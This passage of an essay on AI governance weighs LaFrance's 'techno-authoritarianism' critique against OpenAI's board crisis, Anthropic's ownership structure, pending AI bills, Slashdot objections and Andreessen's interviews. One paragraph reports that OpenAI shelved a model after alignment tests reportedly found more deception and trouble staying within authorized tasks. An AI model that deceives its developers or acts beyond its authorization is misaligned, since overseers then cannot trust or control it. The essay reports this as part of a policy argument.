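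Most of this evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, told the court there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behavior that involved "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Altman denied in court that he was dishonest. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was also on the board, had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he kept the memo from Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make" the directors' discussions "disappear".

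The memo raised safety as a question of Altman's honesty. One section accused him of lying to Mira Murati, a senior executive, about a colleague's opinion on the "DSB", the board that reviewed new models for safety before release. Sutskever had heard this from Murati and never asked the colleague. He also did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had been through the review. He said in 2025 that Altman's removal had been rushed because OpenAI's board was inexperienced, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

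Profit does not fully explain Altman's return either. Microsoft, which had invested billions, gave him great leverage by offering to hire him and any staff who followed. But Sutskever testified that he changed sides to try to save the company from destruction. By his account, when executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that this would be consistent with its mission.

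Public accountability could hardly have lost at OpenAI, where voters had never chosen the directors and could not remove them. The nonprofit board was a private check that failed because, although it could legally dismiss the chief executive, it had too little support among staff and investors to make the dismissal last. That failure supports LaFrance's conclusion better than her own reading does, because OpenAI's founders had designed the nonprofit to keep commercial motives from taking over. Sutskever said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be very good at power, and that it will be "like choosing between different politicians", but he did not say who would choose.

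### Restraint without accountability

The claim that the companies will never restrain themselves has become harder to defend. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the model reportedly showed more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. Holding back a finished product costs money, and LaFrance's description of a race for speed and profit would not lead readers to expect such a decision.

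Two months later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. That position is incompatible with believing in a duty to build whatever is possible. By proposing an agreement among companies, they also effectively admit that one company's caution is not enough while its rivals carry on.

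But this evidence answers only LaFrance's complaint that the companies behave badly. She also objects that they make "world-historic decisions on behalf of a global citizenry that did not elect" them, which would remain true even if every decision were good. OpenAI set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, ran the tests and judged the results. If it had released the model anyway, the public would have had no vote and might not have known about the problem. The limits that Altman and Brockman want would rest on an agreement among companies, and those companies could later loosen the agreement or leave it.

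Ownership shows the same gap at Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees founded and that presents itself as especially concerned with safety. In October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two centers of control:

- A trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board.
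- A single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

The trust is a real check on the founders, and its trustees have less to gain from a rising share price than ordinary directors do. But the public chooses neither the trustees nor the founders, and people who buy the shares will have almost no control. OpenAI's board also looked like a strong check, but when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023, he returned as chief executive within days.

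A defender of the companies could reply that results matter more than procedure, and that experts who restrain themselves may do better than a clumsy regulator. LaFrance has some sympathy with this, given her own doubts about regulation. The reply is strongest while the companies' interests match the public's. If those interests diverge, a company under pressure from investors or a rival may find reasons to lower its own standards, and the public would have no other protection.

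### Voters, bills and campaign money

LaFrance offers no evidence of what the public wants from AI, but recent polling provides some. AP-NORC (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent thought development was too slow. The companies therefore cannot claim public support for their pace, though the poll does not prove that people reject the technology, and many of those who want it to slow down presumably use it.

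Congress has started to respond, in ways that go well beyond the remedies in LaFrance's essay. Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describes three major proposals as of early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would demand of the companies:

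| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for unintended actions of their models that harm others |

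Any of these would bring AI closer to public accountability, because officials who answer to elected politicians could overrule a company. None is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. For now, LaFrance's complaint holds at the federal level, where a developer can release a powerful model without anyone's permission.

The industry is also spending heavily to influence who writes the rules. Andreessen's firm and Brockman were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It supports candidates friendly to the industry and opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. This split weakens LaFrance's picture of an industry with a single ideology.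 It does less to answer her worry about power, because even some lawmakers who favor strict rules may have campaigned with help funded by a company those rules would cover.

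## How technologists answered

No direct reply to LaFrance from a leading technologist has surfaced, though less prominent people did respond to her directly. Andreessen and his allies wrote much of what reads like an answer to her in the last weeks of 2023, before her essay appeared, in reply to other critics of the manifesto. Andreessen made his counter-charge of authoritarianism in December 2024, but did not address it to her.

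### The first readers

Pitt Cyber, the University of Pittsburgh's institute for cyber law, policy and security, recommended the essay around February 2024 as "the best piece we've read" on the techno-authoritarian culture of Silicon Valley. The futurist Gerd Leonhard quoted its ending at length on his blog. Both endorsed LaFrance's conclusions but added no arguments of their own.

The objections came from Slashdot, a news and discussion site popular with programmers. Its post of 4 February 2024, *The Atlantic Warns of a Rising 'Authoritarian Technocracy'*, drew about 70 comments, nearly all under pseudonyms. The commenters were self-selected, so the thread is not evidence of what technologists in general thought. Some had plainly not read the essay. One dismissed it as disguised hatred of Elon Musk, and another replied that it never mentions Musk, although LaFrance names him twice. A third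 said that the techno-optimists were right and AGI was almost here, but that his only fear was that "Techbros" would keep its power to themselves, which is close to LaFrance's own fear.

Three of the objections deserve a proper answer.

### Closing the tab

One commenter wrote, "If I want to avoid the technocracy, I can close my browser tab," but said that if he tried to avoid the government, it would send people with guns to his home. Another, mysidia, compared YouTube's control over its videos to a householder's control over guests, and argued that nobody has to use the service. In the fuller version of his comment on Slashdot, he described choosing whether to use something as a vote and called the arrangement "fully democratic".

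The economist Albert Hirschman introduced terms for this kind of argument in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with a failing institution can leave it (exit) or speak up to change it (voice). Customers mostly rely on exit and citizens on voice. The commenters are in effect arguing that a company doesn't owe people a say if they are free to leave. One reply in the thread brings up voice, pointing out that an American cannot opt out of taxes but Americans can change the tax laws.

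Exit has long been a political ideal among technologists. *No Exit Opportunities* (Farrell, 2024) begins with Ross Ulbricht, who ran the Silk Road drug market on the dark web and was also running a book club there in 2012. He assigned work by the libertarian Murray Rothbard and promised a happier world to those who left ordinary politics for voluntary dealings between individuals.

But exit protects people only if it gets them away from the harm. Someone who finds Facebook tedious can leave, but a Rohingya villager who had never opened an account was still in danger from neighbors and soldiers who had read the incitement there. AI has more cases like the villager's. A novelist cannot withdraw her books from a model that has already learned from them, a job applicant cannot choose whether the employer uses AI to screen applications, and an attack planned with a model can harm people who never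 used it.

Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality, and would have complained loudest, tend to leave first. If everyone who worries about an AI company stops using its products, the remaining users will be less likely to complain.

LaFrance concedes that people may be unable to give up social media entirely or refuse their employer's surveillance software, but she ends by saying, as mysidia does, that people vote each day with their attention. Unlike him, she thinks this is not enough. She is right about AI, since withdrawing attention does nothing about a system that affects people who never look at it. His objection does weaken her case for the word "authoritarian", at least for products that people are free to refuse.

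### Rival elites

A commenter called Raisey-raison thought the essay described only "a battle of elites" between Silicon Valley and governments, which he considered healthy because it kept power dispersed. He mentioned a thesis that democratic ideas took root during Europe's wars of religion because the rulers were too busy fighting each other to suppress them. Another commenter suspected that the press objected to the new oligarchy only because it had benefited more from the old one.

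James Madison defended the US Constitution on similar grounds, arguing that ambition must counteract ambition. But he was writing about offices with legal powers over one another, such as a president's veto. A technology company has no veto over a government, which itself has little legal power over the company without an AI law. The argument also depends on the companies and the government remaining rivals. Raisey-raison himself remarked that they shared much the same social agenda, and within a year several of the richest technologists were guests at Trump's inauguration.

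Competition among the AI companies is a partial check on them, since a rival can hire away staff or expose a bad product, but it also pushes each company to release sooner. A contest among elites helps people outside the industry mainly when one side needs their support, and in that case the vote protects them, as LaFrance argues.

### Every generation's magnates

The third objection came from a commenter called hdyoung, who wrote under the heading "Sigh. I'm getting old." that "our current generation of oligarchs are nothing special." He argued that some small group always reaches the top through talent, work and a great deal of luck, and that other people always insist this group is uniquely bad. He pointed back from the internet to the telephone, industrialization, the printing press and the Black Death.

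He has a point about LaFrance's superlatives. She writes that Silicon Valley is reengineering society more profoundly than any other power center has since, perhaps, the New Deal. The comparison is odd because the New Deal was the program of an elected government, and voters reelected Franklin Roosevelt three times.

The history is a weak argument against regulation, though. Another commenter pointed out that the American government had to break up the telephone monopoly, and that the industrial monopolies had to be dismantled too. People learned to live with the earlier magnates partly by constraining them. Anyone who thinks AI will follow the same course should expect a similar fight over rules, and has no reason to stay out of it. It is unclear whether those rules would come in time, since labor and antitrust law took decades to catch up with the factory and AI companies release new models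 every few months.

### Andreessen's answers to his first critics

The manifesto had many admirers in the industry, including Tobias Lütke of Shopify, Brian Armstrong of Coinbase and Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who all praised it within days. Armstrong was not a neutral reader, because Andreessen's firm had invested in Coinbase. In City Journal that November, Neil Chilson argued that the hostile reception proved the manifesto was working, because much of America's intelligentsia was "pessimistic to the core". That argument is convenient for a defender, since any criticism can be taken as confirmation. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, who had been skeptical of the manifesto, quoted Chilson's remark with some amusement as a description of himself.

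Andreessen gave his fullest answers in late 2023 to James Pethokoukis, a policy writer who had just published a techno-optimist book. Pethokoukis was a friendly interviewer. He had defended the manifesto in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, and in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* he says he has yet to find a word in the manifesto that he disagrees with. But he did put the main criticisms to Andreessen, and several of the answers bear on LaFrance's case.

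Andreessen argued that the public wants all this technology by appealing to "revealed preference", the economists' term for what people's behavior shows about their wishes, whatever they tell pollsters. He said people love these products and the critics type their complaints on iPhones. This restates mysidia's argument about voting in economic terms. Buying a phone shows that a person would rather have it than not, at the going price. It doesn't show how fast that person wants OpenAI to build the next model, because people can't choose a slower pace of development by buying something.

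He then turned to who makes such decisions, and said he was criticizing elite culture, not ordinary people. His example was SpaceX's Starship rocket, which was waiting on its launchpad while officials considered its effect on a species of bird. "There was no vote that we're going to make that tradeoff," he complained. LaFrance could make the same complaint about AI, and it fits her case better than his. The officials were applying environmental laws that Congress had passed and could repeal, while no legislature had ever set the terms on which OpenAI weighs speed against safety.

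Pethokoukis asked Andreessen to defend the line equating slowing AI with murder. Andreessen borrowed the distinction between "the seen and the unseen" from the nineteenth-century economist Frédéric Bastiat. People notice the harm a technology does but overlook the good it would have done if nobody had stopped it. His main example was nuclear power. Andreessen said Richard Nixon wanted a thousand new reactors by 1980, but the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission then approved no plant for forty years. Meanwhile, millions of people a year were dying from the smoke of wood and other fuels they burned at home. He considers deaths caused by holding back medical AI as serious as deaths from shootings.

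The nuclear case shows that caution can cause deaths, but regulators were not the only reason utilities built fewer reactors. Soaring construction costs and slower growth in demand for electricity also discouraged them. Few of the families in poor countries who cook over wood fires could have got electricity from an American reactor anyway. Bastiat's point also applies to the benefits of safety rules, since a catastrophe that a rule prevented is as unseen as a cure that a rule delayed.

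Andreessen answered the charge of utopianism by saying he hopes only to be "slouching towards utopia", the economist Brad DeLong's phrase, by small changes at the margin. He said that technologists are "deeply flawed", and so are the technologies they build. This position is more modest than his wish to drive intelligence and energy to infinity. But if the builders are flawed, it is hard to see why they should be the ones to judge their own flaws, and he offered no outside check except the market.

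His best argument was about regulatory capture. He described the "Baptists and bootleggers" whom economists credit with keeping alcohol prohibition going. The Baptists sincerely thought drink was evil, while the bootleggers got rich because legal sellers had disappeared. In AI, he said, people who sincerely fear extinction give cover to a few large companies that want rules too expensive for any start-up to meet. He thought this was happening openly at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November.

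LaFrance has her own doubts about regulation, so she ought to take this argument seriously. Andreessen has an interest here too, as an investor in start-ups. Later campaign spending only partly fits his theory. Anthropic's spending might be that of a "bootlegger", a company that supports regulation because it stands to profit. But OpenAI's president sided with Andreessen's own firm against state AI laws, which is unlikely to help a large company use regulation to keep out competitors. The danger Andreessen describes is a reason to write rules that bind the largest developers and exempt small ones, rather than to have no rules.

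Andreessen's firm has not backed away from the manifesto. When it reposted Horowitz and Andreessen's conversation in January 2026, it credited the manifesto with "challenging the prevailing pessimistic narrative" about technology and did not reply to LaFrance.

### "Soft authoritarianism"

By the end of 2024, Andreessen was using LaFrance's adjective himself. About four weeks after Trump's election victory, he gave the journalist Bari Weiss a long interview, published by The Free Press as *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He had given at least $4.5 million to committees supporting Trump and was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate. The Free Press disclosed that he and his wife had invested seed money in it.

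He began with Silicon Valley, though his allegation is often remembered as one against the government. He said the Valley had been "on the vanguard" of a "soft authoritarian social revolution" that started ten or twelve years earlier, meaning a repressive culture in which people did not feel free to build things, hire on merit, celebrate success or be patriotic. His support for this part was his own experience of the industry, which is evidence of how one very rich investor felt. Calling social pressure "authoritarian", even when it is oppressive, stretches the word further than LaFrance does, since she is describing companies that set binding rules for billions of users.

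The Biden administration was accused of having "seething contempt" for technology and trying to control AI. Andreessen has said that officials told him in 2024 that they would let only a few large companies, working closely with the state, develop AI, and that funding start-ups was pointless. If they did, that would be a serious abuse and a much more literal technocracy than anything in LaFrance's essay. The claim rests on his account of private conversations. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but it did not limit how many companies could build them.

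Andreessen's remarks about democracy are the more important part of the interview. He had been reading James Burnham, a former Trotskyist who moved to the right in the 1940s and warned of "managerialism", rule by a class of experts. He also took from Burnham the "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that a small organized minority ends up running every society because large majorities cannot organize. "Democracy is never actually a thing," Andreessen said, and the idea that the people are in charge is "just a myth". He answered "both" when Weiss asked whether he was a turncoat or someone who had seen the corruption of the old oligarchy and switched to a new one.

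LaFrance had to infer an antidemocratic outlook from a manifesto that praises liberal democracies. Ten months after her essay, Marc Andreessen, its main target, told an interviewer that popular rule does not exist. He was describing all societies, and he allowed that an elite may govern well or badly. Still, the claim weakens his earlier complaint about "unelected, and unaccountable" experts, because if it is true, nobody is accountable to the people and an election could not change that. It also fits poorly with his celebration of an election in which voters had just replaced one elite with another.

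### Optimists with reservations

Some people take a position between Andreessen's and LaFrance's. They like technology but do not trust its makers to police themselves. Most of them wrote before her essay appeared. The AI entrepreneur and critic Gary Marcus answered Andreessen's manifesto within days with "I am a techno-optimist, too," as Fortune (2023) reported, and added that long-term optimism does not require ignoring the risks.

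The economics blogger Noah Smith worked out the most careful version. Smith (2023), in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, endorsed the manifesto on 21 October but rebuilt the idea to his own taste. He draws two distinctions:

- A "positive" optimist thinks there is a lot of useful technology left to discover, while a "normative" one thinks that new technology makes the world better.
- A "passive" optimist expects these things to happen whatever people do, while an "active" one thinks they depend on choosing the right policies.

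Smith's position is both positive and normative, with reservations, and mostly active. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Smith's post an "excellent piece" the same day and said he shared that position.

Smith accepts Andreessen's point that innovation works like philanthropy, but replies that philanthropy never supplies enough of anything, so the state has to pay for research. He says public money helped produce the internet, nuclear power and the Covid vaccines. He also argues that bureaucracy and monopolies don't belong on Andreessen's list of enemies. A competent agency can quickly approve a project that lawsuits would delay for years, and Bell Labs, part of the telephone monopoly, invented the transistor.

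Smith's answer to the kind of charge LaFrance would make is that inventors give society more choices rather than gaining power over it, and that "how it gets used is out of your hands". This describes the transistor fairly well, but it is much less true of an AI model that stays on its developer's servers, where the company decides who may use it, for what, and when to change it. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had never left its control. Smith also admits that a society's choices can narrow an individual's, noting that it is a lot harder to go off the grid in the age of cell phones. This concedes more to the critics of exit than the Slashdot commenters did.

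Dave Karpf, a scholar of media and politics, replied a few days later that Smith was really a pragmatist. Almost anyone, Karpf included, can agree that technology will help if people choose good policies, and a pessimist could make the same claim in gloomier terms. He thought the important part of Andreessen's optimism was its political project of shielding investors and founders from democratic accountability. That week, California had ordered the robotaxi company Cruise off its roads after one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, and the company had misled regulators about the accident. Karpf argued that, by the manifesto's logic, the regulators did the greater wrong because they delayed a technology that may one day save lives. Andreessen had not commented on Cruise, but the inference is hard to avoid if slowing AI is murder, as the manifesto claims. Karpf reached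 LaFrance's conclusion three months before she did, and his argument didn't require showing that a whole industry shares the same beliefs.

Smith has continued to defend his side in *The poverty of anti-tech thought*, which addresses Henry Farrell's 2024 criticisms of Smith's negative review of *Power and Progress*. In that book, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that ordinary people share in the gains from technology only when they have the power to insist on it.

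Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed another middle course in November 2023. He would speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines and secure software, ahead of those that favor attackers or concentrate control. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admired how the proposal combined ideas that people usually think are in tension. Buterin has also debated Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, on the podcast of LaFrance's opponents Horowitz and Andreessen. They discussed who controls the acceleration of AI, which is also LaFrance's question.

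The statistician Nate Silver went through Andreessen's manifesto line by line for his 2024 book *On the Edge*. He counted about 108 statements, agreed with 84 percent of them, and thought most of the rest were exaggerated. But he disagrees with Andreessen about accelerating AI, a technology that might threaten human survival. The percentage understates that disagreement because it gives a remark about adventure the same weight as a claim about AI.

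The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged Andreessen most forcefully on AI. In June 2023 he rebutted an earlier Andreessen essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", which argued that AI is only code that people build, own and control, and that it will not come alive and want to kill anyone. Patel objected that this does not address the real worry. He argued that developers train these systems rather than write their behavior line by line, and that a system can pursue an aim its makers did not intend without being alive. Andreessen, who had been a guest on Patel's podcast that February, blocked him on Twitter.
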